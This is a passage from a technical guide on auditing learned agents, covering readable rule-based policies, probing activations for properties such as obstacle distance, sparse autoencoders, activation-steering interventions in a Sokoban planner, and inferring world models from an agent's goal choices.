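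The pruning method that did best on most tasks removes the branches that the policy visits least, then checks that the average reward hasn't dropped too far. The check is there because, as Ringer and Tokic point out, some rarely visited branches are crucial. But this check can easily miss the branches that matter most for safety. If a branch is needed in one drive out of 1,000, a test of 100 drives has about a 90% chance of never using it. An auditor should therefore replay the known emergencies after every cut.

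### Networks that must use named properties

Developers can build the readable part in from the start instead of distilling a finished network. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the agent turns the input into properties that people have named, and the next part chooses the action from those properties alone. If the only properties are distance, speed and whether an object is in the car's path, the colour of the car ahead can affect braking only by changing one of those estimates.

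Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built SCoBots, agents that combine fixed rules with a learned network, for nine Atari games. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a method called VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree. With some guidance from people about which concepts to use, the agents did at least as well as ordinary networks on all nine games.

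The researchers also found a previously unnoticed fault in agents that play Pong, where the player must hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. When they read the tree, they saw that it chose actions from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the two are nearly always at the same height (correlation above 99%). The ball also flickers on the screen, which may be why the agent relied on the opponent's paddle.

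Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary networks trained on the same game fell to the level of random play. The ordinary networks' decisions had usually been explained with importance maps, images that highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision. These maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. With the SCoBots, the researchers could delete the opponent from the list of objects and retrain, and the new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

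The first SCoBots were readable, but they learned the same shortcut as the networks, and someone still had to read the tree and realise that it was odd.

A strict bottleneck makes part of the audit much easier. The named properties are present because the designer put them there, and the auditor can read the rules to see how the agent acts on them. A proof can also cover every combination of their values. The values can still be wrong, though. The bottleneck also loses some of these benefits if the designer adds a side channel that passes unnamed information to the part that chooses the action, as in at least one earlier design. An auditor should ask whether there is a side channel, because the diagram of the agent may look almost the same with or without one.

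The relations affect performance as well as readability. When the researchers removed them and left only the objects' own properties, the tree-based agents did worse on six of the nine games. Networks did noticeably worse on only one, since they can calculate a distance from two positions, while a tree can only approximate it with many separate tests. A larger tree might recover the loss on one of the six games, but it would be harder to read. For a task like Seaquest, adding the right relations may therefore be a better first step than abandoning rules.

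### A network and rules side by side

A designer who can't name everything the agent needs can let rules make some decisions and a network make others. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combine the two at every step. The network chooses from pixels and the rules choose from a list of objects, and each gives a probability for every action. The agent then mixes them:

final probability = β × network + (1 − β) × rules,

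where β is between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. Suppose β is 0.8, the network gives braking a probability of 10%, and the rules give it 90%. The agent brakes with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. Reading the rules alone would give an auditor quite the wrong impression.

A language model wrote the rules, and training adjusted how much weight each one carried. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders while monkeys attack, one rule favours moving right when the player is to the left of a ladder on the same floor. Other rules set β, favouring the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close and the rules when nothing is around.

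The mixture scored higher than either a network or rules alone in all three games tested. On a scale where 100 is roughly human performance, it scored 474 on Kangaroo, against 98 for the better of two networks and 112 for a leading rule-based agent. On Seaquest it scored 95, against 61 for the better network and below zero for the same rule-based agent. The researchers had deliberately left some moves, such as punching the monkeys, out of what they told the language model, so the mixture had to learn these through its network. When they removed the enemies or barrels from the games, one of the networks scored zero in all three, while the mixture still collected some reward, though its results varied widely.

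This design is a problem for auditors because the neural part, which Shindo and colleagues acknowledge is less interpretable, takes over in Kangaroo when an enemy is near. A car with the same arrangement would follow readable rules on an empty road and switch to the network as a cyclist got close. Auditors would usually prefer the opposite, with a network for ordinary driving and a simple rule that brakes when the stopping distance is about to run out. Reversing the roles in the game would probably lower scores, since the network provides the fine control that the rules lack, but a car can brake hard without fine control.

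### Checking what feeds the rules

Distilled trees, bottlenecks and mixtures all depend on a separate component to identify what is in the scene. In these studies that component was mostly a program that did so nearly perfectly. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory instead of recognising them on the screen, and Shindo and colleagues used the same tool. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree a few numbers about the ball and paddle, which they consider reasonable for safety-critical systems. A car can't read objects from memory in this way, so it usually needs a neural network to find the cyclist in the image, and that network is as opaque as the one the rules replaced.

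The braking example shows how a correct rule can still cause a crash. At 15 m/s, the car needs 23.25 metres to stop, including the delay before its brakes take hold. Allowing another 1.5 metres for one control cycle, an engineer writes:

if an object is in the path and its distance is 24.75 metres or less, brake.

Anyone can check this rule, and it is right for this speed and surface. But the car can follow it exactly and still hit an object if the perception network is wrong. If the network overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the command goes out when the object is at most 21.75 metres away. That is at least 1.5 metres too late, and the car hits the object at 4.2 m/s (15 km/h) or more. If the network doesn't report the object at all, the car hits it at full speed.

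Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect perception by making the object list miss 5% of objects and adding random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The agents learned to play about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. However, a neural network chose the actions in this test, not a tree. Random misses are also easier to cope with than real ones. If each frame independently has a 5% chance of missing an obstacle, the chance of missing it three times in a row is about 1 in 8,000. But a perception network that fails to recognise a trailer lying on its side may miss it in every frame until the crash. Delfosse and colleagues report that replacing the program with learned object detection lowers performance.

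An auditor can separate faults in the rules from faults in perception by running the same simulated approaches twice. The first run gives the rules the simulator's true values, and the second gives them the perception network's estimates. Suppose the car hits the obstacle in 1 of 1,000 approaches in the first run and in 13 in the second. The collision in the first run comes from the rules or the brakes, and at least 12 of the 13 in the second come from perception. The auditor can then replace one estimate at a time with its true value. If correcting the distance prevents 10 of those 12 collisions, developers should improve the distance estimate first. A common mistake is to do only the first run and report its result as the performance of the whole agent.

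This test can't find a property that nobody named. If the rules have no entry for ice, supplying the true values for everything else won't make the car brake earlier. Delfosse and colleagues note a similar limit in the game MsPacman, where a list of objects doesn't describe the maze. A readable picture of the street also helps only if the rest of the system uses it properly, which didn't happen in the fatal 2018 crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona.

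### How to choose

Developers should answer the following questions in order, separately for each decision the agent makes, because the same car can brake by rule and steer with a neural network.

1. **Can people name what the decision depends on?** Start from the list of required properties, and check whether two people would label the same scene in the same way. They would for "an object is in the car's path". For a robot folding a towel they might agree on where the corners are but not on how the cloth is bunched. If important properties have no clear name, leave that decision to a network and plan for more testing.

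2. **How many numbers does it need?** Thirty nearby vehicles with a position and a velocity in two directions each make 120 numbers. The braking decision may need only the four already specified for it, such as whether something is in the path and how far away it is. Work out such relations before training anything. With about 20 numbers or fewer, distil both a tree and a small network and compare them, since the results of Kohler and colleagues give no reason to prefer either in advance. With more than 100, expect a small policy to struggle. The evidence says little about the range in between.

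3. **What does a mistake cost?** If a mistake could injure someone, require the developer to report how the best readable version does, and compare rare failures instead of average scores. Suppose the network hits the obstacle in 2 of 10,000 approaches and the rules hit it in 3. The difference could easily be chance, so the rules are the better choice. If the rules hit it in 40, readability is costing lives, and the developer should keep the network and spend the effort on testing it. If a mistake only means that a warehouse robot takes longer, average scores are enough.

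4. **Does it fit in the control cycle?** A tree adds only a few comparisons, so perception usually takes most of the time. A mixture needs the rules and the network to finish before it can act. Suppose the network takes 50 milliseconds, finding the objects takes 80 and applying the rules takes 10. Running in parallel, the two sides need 90 milliseconds, which leaves 10 in a 100-millisecond cycle. If finding the objects sometimes takes 95, the mixture will be late. The times that Kohler and colleagues measured can't settle this, because they slowed every policy down to one operation at a time.

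For the car approaching the obstacle, these answers favour a short braking rule that uses four named values, with a learned network to estimate the ones that come from the camera. The auditor can check the rule in an afternoon. Most of the remaining work is checking whether the network estimates the distance correctly.

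## Reading the situation model with probes before deployment

When a perception network passes a distance to a braking rule, an auditor can check that distance against the simulator's log. A network that turns camera frames straight into brake commands doesn't output a distance, so the auditor has to decode it from the activations with a probe. Fitting a linear probe is quick, but most of the work is collecting suitable recordings and ruling out other explanations for a good score.

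### Recording and splitting

The auditor first runs the agent through many simulated approaches. In every control cycle, the simulator stores the activations of each layer together with the true value of each property on the list. Both records have to refer to the same moment, because an offset of even one cycle would create a distance error larger than the 1-metre tolerance. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) carefully matched the time steps when they probed OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model for robots, in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*.

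The properties should also vary independently. If the car in the recordings always slows down as it nears the obstacle, a probe can estimate the distance from the speed alone. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem in MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm. The researchers moved the arm and the target object separately, combining ten arm poses with five object positions in each of 945 simulated scenes, so the horizontal position of one did not help predict that of the other.

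Next, the auditor should set aside whole recorded episodes for testing, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. If a random 80% of frames go into training instead, about 96% of the test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A probe can then score well by recognising the street and giving the distance it learned for that neighbour.

Splitting by episode may still be too lenient. Lu and colleagues split their data this way, but their ten tasks used the same objects in the same starting places, apart from two bowls, so each test episode closely resembled the training ones. The MolmoBot study held out whole houses, and for a car, an auditor should similarly hold out whole streets.

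### Fitting the probes and checking them

The auditor then fits a linear probe for each property at each layer, usually with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. OpenVLA has 33 layers to probe, so four properties need 132 probes, and some will score well by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the best layer on one set of episodes and report its score on another.

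For a quantity such as distance, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values).

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always gives the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

The auditor next fits a non-linear probe, usually a small network with one or two hidden layers, to the same data. If it does about as well as the linear probe, the auditor can keep the linear one. If it does much better, either the activations contain the property in a form that a linear probe misses or the larger probe is computing the property on its own, and controls help to tell which.

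One control is to compare against the raw input, as Jeon and colleagues did. Another is to probe an untrained copy of the network, since even random layers pass on much of their input. A partly trained network can be more informative than an untrained one. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed the robot model π0.5 for how much of a task remained and got an R² of 0.83. They got 0.69 from the general vision-language model that π0.5 builds on, which had no robot training, so most of the 0.83 did not depend on learning to control a robot.

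A third control shuffles the true values among the frames, which leaves the probe nothing to learn. If it still scores well on the test episodes, that points to a leak in the split. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a more demanding version for language models, called the control task. It gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so if it does well, it may also have relied on memorisation for its score on the real property. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

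For the car, an auditor could give each street a random "distance" and test the probe on new approaches in the same streets. Suppose a non-linear probe scores 0.95 on the real distances and 0.80 on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 0.93 and 0.10. The linear probe's result is much more convincing, although it scores slightly lower on the real distances.

Another useful check is to remove the source of the information and see whether the probe fails. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used probes to tell whether an object in a picture was the one a question referred to. When the question came before the picture, accuracy rose from chance (50%) to a peak in the middle and late layers. Without the question, it stayed at chance in every layer. An auditor of the car could delete the obstacle from the camera images but leave it in the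 log. If the probe still gives the right distance, it is relying on something else, such as how long the approach has lasted.

Finally, the auditor tests the probe, without refitting it, under conditions that differ from those in the recordings, such as rain, an unfamiliar kind of obstacle, or an obstacle that appears at an unusual moment.

### Probing two simulators of Atari games

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, carried out many of these steps on IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learned to simulate Atari games. Both are world models, but Zhang probed them for the current positions of the ball and the paddle, which belong to a situation model. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames of Pong and 10,000 of Breakout, where the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and took the true positions from the game's memory. Zhang fitted each probe on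 four fifths of the frames and tested it on the rest, five times over, but doesn't say whether frames from the same episode could appear in both sets. If they could, the scores may be too high.

These are the R² values for Breakout, from the best layer of each network:

| Property | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, non-linear | DIAMOND, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
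| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle has the best score but is the least interesting result, because a linear probe on the raw pixels already gets 0.999. This is probably because the paddle moves along a single row, so a weighted sum of the pixels gives its position. The score confirms that IRIS keeps this information, but not that it computed anything new. Without the raw-input control, an auditor could easily have presented this score as the main finding.

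For the ball, the gain over raw pixels looks enormous partly because the baseline is misleading. The pixel probe scored far below zero, which usually means that a probe has fitted chance patterns in its training data. A 64 × 64 image has at least 4,096 numbers, and each probe had only 8,000 frames to learn from. Even the probes on shuffled labels, which should score about zero, scored around −0.5. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the pixel probe would probably have reached at least zero. IRIS still seems likely to have done some of the processing needed to locate the ball, but less than the two scores suggest. An auditor should tune the penalty separately for each control.

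Most of that work happens early in the network. The part of IRIS that compresses each image reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten layers after it add only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the later layers deal with how the game changes over time, which probes on single frames can't fully assess. In Pong, where there are no bricks, linear probes located the ball with an R² of at least 0.95 in both networks. (Zhang also altered the activations to see whether the predictions changed, which is a test of use rather than presence.)

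### From R² to an error in metres

Tolerances are in metres or pixels, so the auditor has to convert the score:

error = spread × √(1 − R²).

The spread is the standard deviation of the true values in the test frames, and the error is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. Zhang doesn't give the spread in pixels. If it were 40 pixels for the ball in both directions, always guessing the average position would give an error of 40 pixels. An R² of 0.85 would then mean an error of about 15 pixels, and 0.58 would mean about 26. A score of 0.58 therefore cuts the error by only about a third, even though it is more than halfway to a perfect score of 1.

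Now suppose the paddle is 16 pixels wide and the agent must know the ball's horizontal position to within 8 pixels to hit it. An error of 15 pixels is nearly twice the tolerance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the decoded position is close enough in only about 40% of frames. Turning the formula round gives the score the auditor should require:

R² = 1 − (error / spread)².

An error of 8 pixels requires an R² of 0.96 but would still leave about a third of the frames outside the tolerance. Getting 95% of them inside requires an error of about 4 pixels, which means an R² of 0.99.

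The 15-pixel error includes the probe's own error as well as the network's. The non-linear probe, which scores 0.91, reduces it to 12 pixels, and a better probe might reduce it further. So the auditor can conclude that IRIS encodes the ball's position at least this accurately, but not that IRIS's own error is 15 pixels.

The same R² can be good enough on one set of recordings and useless on another. If the distances to the obstacle have a spread of 20 metres, an R² of 0.99 means an error of 2 metres, twice the tolerance in the braking example. Meeting the tolerance would require an R² of 0.9975. On a set of approaches with a spread of only 5 metres, the same 2-metre error gives an R² of 0.84. A developer can therefore raise the score by adding many frames in which the obstacle is very far away, without improving the agent.

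MolmoBot fitted one probe for distances to the target below 15 centimetres and another for 15 to 70 centimetres. The short-range probe had a lower R² (about 0.7, against 0.84) but a smaller error (1.3 centimetres, against 3.6). The two probes used almost entirely different directions in the activations, and a single probe for the whole range did worse than the pair. An auditor of a car should likewise fit a separate probe for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake.

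R² also doesn't measure the direction of an error, but the distance tolerance limits only overestimates. With an error of 1 metre and no bias, about 16% of the estimates would be more than a metre too long. Reporting that share directly is better, for the frames between the obstacle's appearance and the ninth control cycle, by which the agent must have the distance right.

### What probes have found in robot models

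Lu and colleagues decoded true-or-false statements from OpenVLA, such as whether a bowl was on a plate or in the robot's grasp. They used 50 successful episodes and got more than 90% right in most layers. They did not find the pattern they had expected, in which statements about objects would be easier to decode from early layers and statements about actions from late ones.

The scores are less impressive than they look. Lu and colleagues removed statements that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, but if a statement is true in 3% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is still right 97% of the time. An auditor should compare each score with the score from always giving the most common answer, or average the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false ones. Lu and colleagues also say that the scenes varied too little, which made the task easier.

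In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) decoded the position of the robot's hand from OpenVLA, π0.5 and two related models, with R² values between 0.81 and 1.00. This may be the paddle problem again, because some of the models receive the robot's measured position as input. OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction, so it must get the position from the image. In every model, commands for the next movement were harder to decode than the robot's present state.

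The source of the information is clearer in the MolmoBot study, because the part of the model that the researchers probed receives images and text but no measurements from the arm. In houses that were not in the probes' training data, they decoded the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 and the target object's with 0.75. They then subtracted each scene's average, because tables differ in height and a probe could partly predict an object's height from the scene alone. The gripper's score stayed at 0.92, but the target's fell to 0.57. The lower figure is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know whether the model tracks an object that moves within a scene.

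The researchers also used a probe to decode whether the gripper was touching the target. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 65% for always giving the most common answer. Contact comes at a predictable stage in ordinary episodes, so the probe might only have been tracking progress through the task. When they tested this by moving the object into the open gripper early or pulling it away during a grasp, the probe still performed well above chance.

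A probe for MolmoBot's current phase of the task (reaching, grasping, transporting or placing) averaged 92% accuracy across the four phases, where guessing gives 25%. MolmoBot normally receives the current image and one from eight steps earlier. When it instead received the current image twice, as if nothing had moved, the phase decoded during reaching shifted towards grasping.

The model's commands changed too. During reaching, the share of steps in which it commanded the gripper to close rose by 43 percentage points. So the probe probably read the model correctly, and the error was in the model's picture of its situation. The researchers think that in the training demonstrations the arm usually stood still while the gripper closed. Whenever a decoded value disagrees with the log, an auditor should check what the agent does before concluding that the probe failed.

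MolmoBot also represents objects differently depending on the instruction. A single probe can read the target's position, but the researchers found no comparable map of the other objects on the table, which showed up only in the activations for the image patches where they were visible. If a robot must know where a person's hand is, a good probe score for the cup it is picking up is not evidence that it does.

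### Looking for properties nobody listed

Probes find only what the auditor chooses to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It is a small network that has to reproduce the activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which may be active at once. For 1,024 activations, it might have 4,096 features and use 64 at a time. Under this restriction, single features often respond to something a person can recognise. The auditor looks up the moments when a feature is strongest and tries to work out what they have in common.

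*Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes the largest attempt to apply this to robots among the studies discussed here. The researchers trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models and found features for 79 concepts, such as "open", "push" and "bowl". But they found these features by comparing tasks that involved a concept with tasks that didn't, so they still started from a list of named concepts.

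Some of the feature names have little evidence behind them. The feature named "interact" perfectly separates the one task that involves interacting from the other nine in the set. But a feature unrelated to interacting would be strongest in that task about one time in ten, so among thousands of features, hundreds could do so by luck. Testing the feature on new tasks would determine whether its name is right.

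Features can reproduce a model's activations accurately and still lose information the robot needs. π0.5 holds separate activations for 50 positions in its planned sequence of actions. When the researchers averaged these before computing the features, then ran the robot on the reproduced activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder had captured more than 95% of the variance. The averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. With separate features for each position, the robot succeeded about 80% of the time. Another model, X-VLA, did better with averaging, so the right method depends on the model.

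Features may not carry over to new environments either. An autoencoder trained on X-VLA's activations in one simulated environment reproduced them with an R² of 0.99. In another environment, its R² was 0.34 at the first layer and zero or below by the middle layers. Features learned on a test track may therefore be useless on the road, so an auditor should check the reproduction error on road data before interpreting them.

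*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* also raises the problem that sparse autoencoders assume each concept lies along a single direction. MolmoBot represents distance to the target along two directions, so an autoencoder might split this representation into features that each look incomplete.

For now, sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding new properties to probe. Suppose a feature activates strongly before most of the car's simulated collisions and none of the listed properties explains it. If the recordings show that the road was wet each time, the auditor can add "wet road" to the list, get its true values from the simulator and fit an ordinary probe.

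### When a probe finds nothing

A low score may only mean that the auditor used the wrong kind of probe. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a non-linear probe on the same activations scored 0.91. Too little data can also make a probe miss information that is present. The pixel probe scored −1.31 for the ball, although the pixels must contain its position because IRIS has no other source for it.

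An auditor can miss information by probing the wrong activations. In MolmoBot, the target's position within a scene appears in the activations for the instruction's words, and only after about a third of the layers. The image activations contain little of it at any layer. An auditor would naturally start with the image, and might well conclude that the model doesn't represent the position.

The wording of the property can matter just as much, as researchers found with the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, which they called Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves without showing it a board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), they reported that probes could recover which squares held black or white discs. Othello-GPT became the standard example of a network that represents something it is never shown. But only non-linear probes worked well, so it was unclear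 how much of the board state the probes were computing themselves.

Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes could also recover the board state, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The probes had to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides in turn. A driving network might represent the time until contact instead of the distance in metres, so an auditor should try several ways of expressing a property before concluding that the network doesn't represent it.

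If a probe fails to find the distance in the activations, two checks help show how much that failure means. The first is to fit the same probe to something the activations almost certainly contain, such as the car's own speed if the network receives it as input and needs it for braking. If that fails too, the recordings or the probe are probably at fault. The second is to add an artificial distance signal to the activations, weaken it step by step, and note when the probe stops detecting it. If the probe misses a signal that would give the distance to within half a metre, its failure on the real activations is very little evidence that they lack the distance.

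If the probe passes both checks but still cannot recover the distance from any layer, the auditor should record the probes, layers and data used. The requirement remains unproven. The developer can either add a distance output and train the network to make it accurate, or rely on tests of whether the car brakes.

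## Testing whether the agent acts on what the probe reads

Suppose a probe uses a driving network's activations to estimate an obstacle's distance to within a metre. This suggests that the activations contain accurate distance information, but it doesn't show that the car brakes because of it. To test that, the auditor has to change something inside the network or in its input and see whether the braking changes as predicted.

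### Why a network may not use what it holds

Training doesn't necessarily remove information that the task doesn't need, so some of it can reach the later layers without affecting the output.

Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, both equal the distance to the obstacle in every recording the auditor has, but the later layers compute the brake command from h₂ alone. A probe that reads h₁ makes no errors on these recordings, even though changing h₁ wouldn't affect the braking. The auditor can't tell from the probe's score which activation the brake command depends on, because h₁ and h₂ never differ in the recordings.

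### The intervention, step by step

A car is travelling at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 30 metres ahead. It needs 23.25 metres to stop, so it does not need to brake yet.

1. **Predict the change.** If the activations held a distance of 20 metres instead of 30, the car should brake at once. The auditor writes this down beforehand, along with what should stay the same, such as the steering.

2. **Push the activations along the probe direction.** For a linear probe g(h) = w·h + b, the auditor replaces h with h + Δ·w/|w|², where |w| is the length of the weight vector. This changes the decoded value by exactly Δ, here −10 metres. If |w| is 0.5, the push has a length of 10/0.5 = 20.

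3. **Push in random directions by the same amount.** With 128 activations, a random push of length 20 typically changes the decoded distance by less than a metre. If the car brakes anyway, it is probably reacting to the disturbance and not to the distance. With 19 random directions, a probe direction that is no better than they are has only a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all.

4. **Count successes.** The auditor repeats this over many approaches, and also tries the reverse. With the obstacle really 20 metres away, a push of +10 metres should stop the car from braking (in a simulator, of course).

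The auditor usually has to repeat the push in every control cycle, because the next camera frame brings back the true distance.

If nothing happens, the network may still use the distance but hold a second copy of it elsewhere. One check is to copy in the layer's entire activations from a recording in which the obstacle really was 20 metres away. If the car now brakes, the layer carries a braking signal outside the probe direction. If it doesn't, the signal probably takes another route through the network.

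### A Sokoban player that plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough tests of this kind. The agent it studies plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by trial and error and has no built-in world model. Each of its three layers holds 32 activations for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues call these updates "ticks".

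The researchers probed for two concepts on each square:

- whether the player will step onto the square later, and from which direction next time
- whether the player will push a box off the square later, and in which direction next time

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. These are projections in Endsley's sense, because the correct value for a square depends on what the agent does later. The researchers could therefore label a square only after the episode ended.

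A linear probe for one square needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, tested them on 1,000, and scored them by macro-F1 because the answer for most squares is "never". The probes did far better on the activations than on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input barely helped, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square.

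The decoded arrows, when drawn on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent first formed a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues read this as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but the evidence consists of examples and is the weakest part of their case.

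To test whether extra time improves the plan, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro-F1 rose over those ticks, so the decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent later did.

They designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so disrupting its play did not count. In one set of levels the routes were for the player, and in the other they were for a box. The table gives the success rates in percent. The random vectors they added were about as large as the probe vectors.

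| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe direction | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random direction | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe direction | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

In many cases, random pushes worked about 30% of the time, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The 56.2% success rate for the box's route in layer 1 is only 25 points better than random, though it would look like a clear success without this control. The layer 3 result is much more convincing, at 80.6% against 4.1% for random pushes.

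The random directions also varied widely in how often they worked. For the player's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across five of them was 38 points, which was larger than the average. An auditor who tried only one random direction could easily have concluded that random pushes never work or that they work most of the time.

The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs, each in eight rotated and reflected versions, so the results are less certain than they would be with 200 unrelated levels.

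Earlier research had found that DRC agents solve more levels if they get extra time to think. To see whether the plans explain this, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps, for the first 50 million of 250 million. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could decode the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it first stood still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. Many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence, but it fits with the improvement they saw within single episodes.

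For an agent like this, the accuracy of the situation model depends on how many ticks the agent gets. An auditor should therefore test the agent with the number of ticks that fits into the control cycle, because extra ticks on a workstation would make it look better than it will be in service.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but say it remains open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments. Interventions are unusually easy in Sokoban because the activations are laid out like the board and the researchers knew which ones to change, which is seldom true of driving networks.

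### Pushes without a control

In a similar test on IRIS, the network that simulates Atari games, Zhang pushed the activations in one of the middle layers along the probe directions for properties of the ball and the paddle in Breakout. Zhang then measured how much IRIS's predictions changed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL divergence correlated with the size of the push at 0.96 or higher for every property, and Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations.

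The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang doesn't report any pushes in random directions, which could well have given the same correlation. The divergence is zero without a push, and for small pushes in any direction that affects the output, it grows roughly with the square of the push's size. Evenly spaced numbers starting from zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own squares. Large pushes in any direction can also disturb the output.

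The size of the effect is more informative than the correlation. At the same push length of 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's. But pushes of equal length may not move the two decoded positions by the same number of pixels, because the shift also depends on |w|. A fairer comparison would use pushes that move each decoded position the same distance, say 5 pixels.

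KL divergence also doesn't show how the predictions changed. If the auditor pushes the decoded ball 5 pixels to the right, the next predicted image should show the ball about 5 pixels further right. The divergence could be the same if the ball vanished from the image, but that would count against the claim. Zhang acknowledges that pushing along a single direction is a coarse test.

In another test, Zhang took the 16 tokens IRIS uses to describe each image and replaced them one at a time with zeros, an average or a random token. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements. The most important token covered the score and some of the bricks. This shows that the region matters, but not which property of it IRIS uses.

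### What an agent's choices reveal

When developers don't give an auditor access to activations, the auditor can still learn something from which goals the agent chooses to pursue. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's choices contain a world model, and gives an algorithm for extracting it.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in and chooses its actions without randomness. It also accepts goals, which can be sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n.

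The agent need not be perfect, but it must satisfy a regret bound. For every goal up to depth n,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds.

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

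The algorithm works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot lifts a wet box, and the box slips 30% of the time. The auditor gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- start by lifting, then lift the box 20 times with at most k slips
- start by waiting, then lift the box 20 times with more than k slips

The robot's first action shows whether it is pursuing at most k slips or more than k. When k is 5, the chance of at most 5 slips is 42% and the chance of more is 58%, so a perfect agent waits. When k is 6, the chance of at most 6 slips is 61%, so it lifts. The auditor raises k until the choice switches, then subtracts a half from that k and divides by the number of lifts, which gives an estimated slip rate of 5.5/20 = 0.275. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.3, it could switch at k = 5, because 42% is just over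 seven tenths of 58%, and the estimate would drop to 0.225.

The auditor only needs the robot's first action, so the robot never has to lift anything. A goal with 20 lifts has a depth of 41, since each lift takes two sub-goals and the first action adds one. At that depth, with δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.11. To halve that bound, the auditor needs goals about four times as deep.

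The guarantee is poor for rare events, such as the box slipping or a car meeting a patch of ice. If the box slips once in 1,000 lifts, the permitted error at depth 41 is about 0.007, seven times the probability of a slip. An agent can therefore satisfy the bound while treating a slip as impossible.

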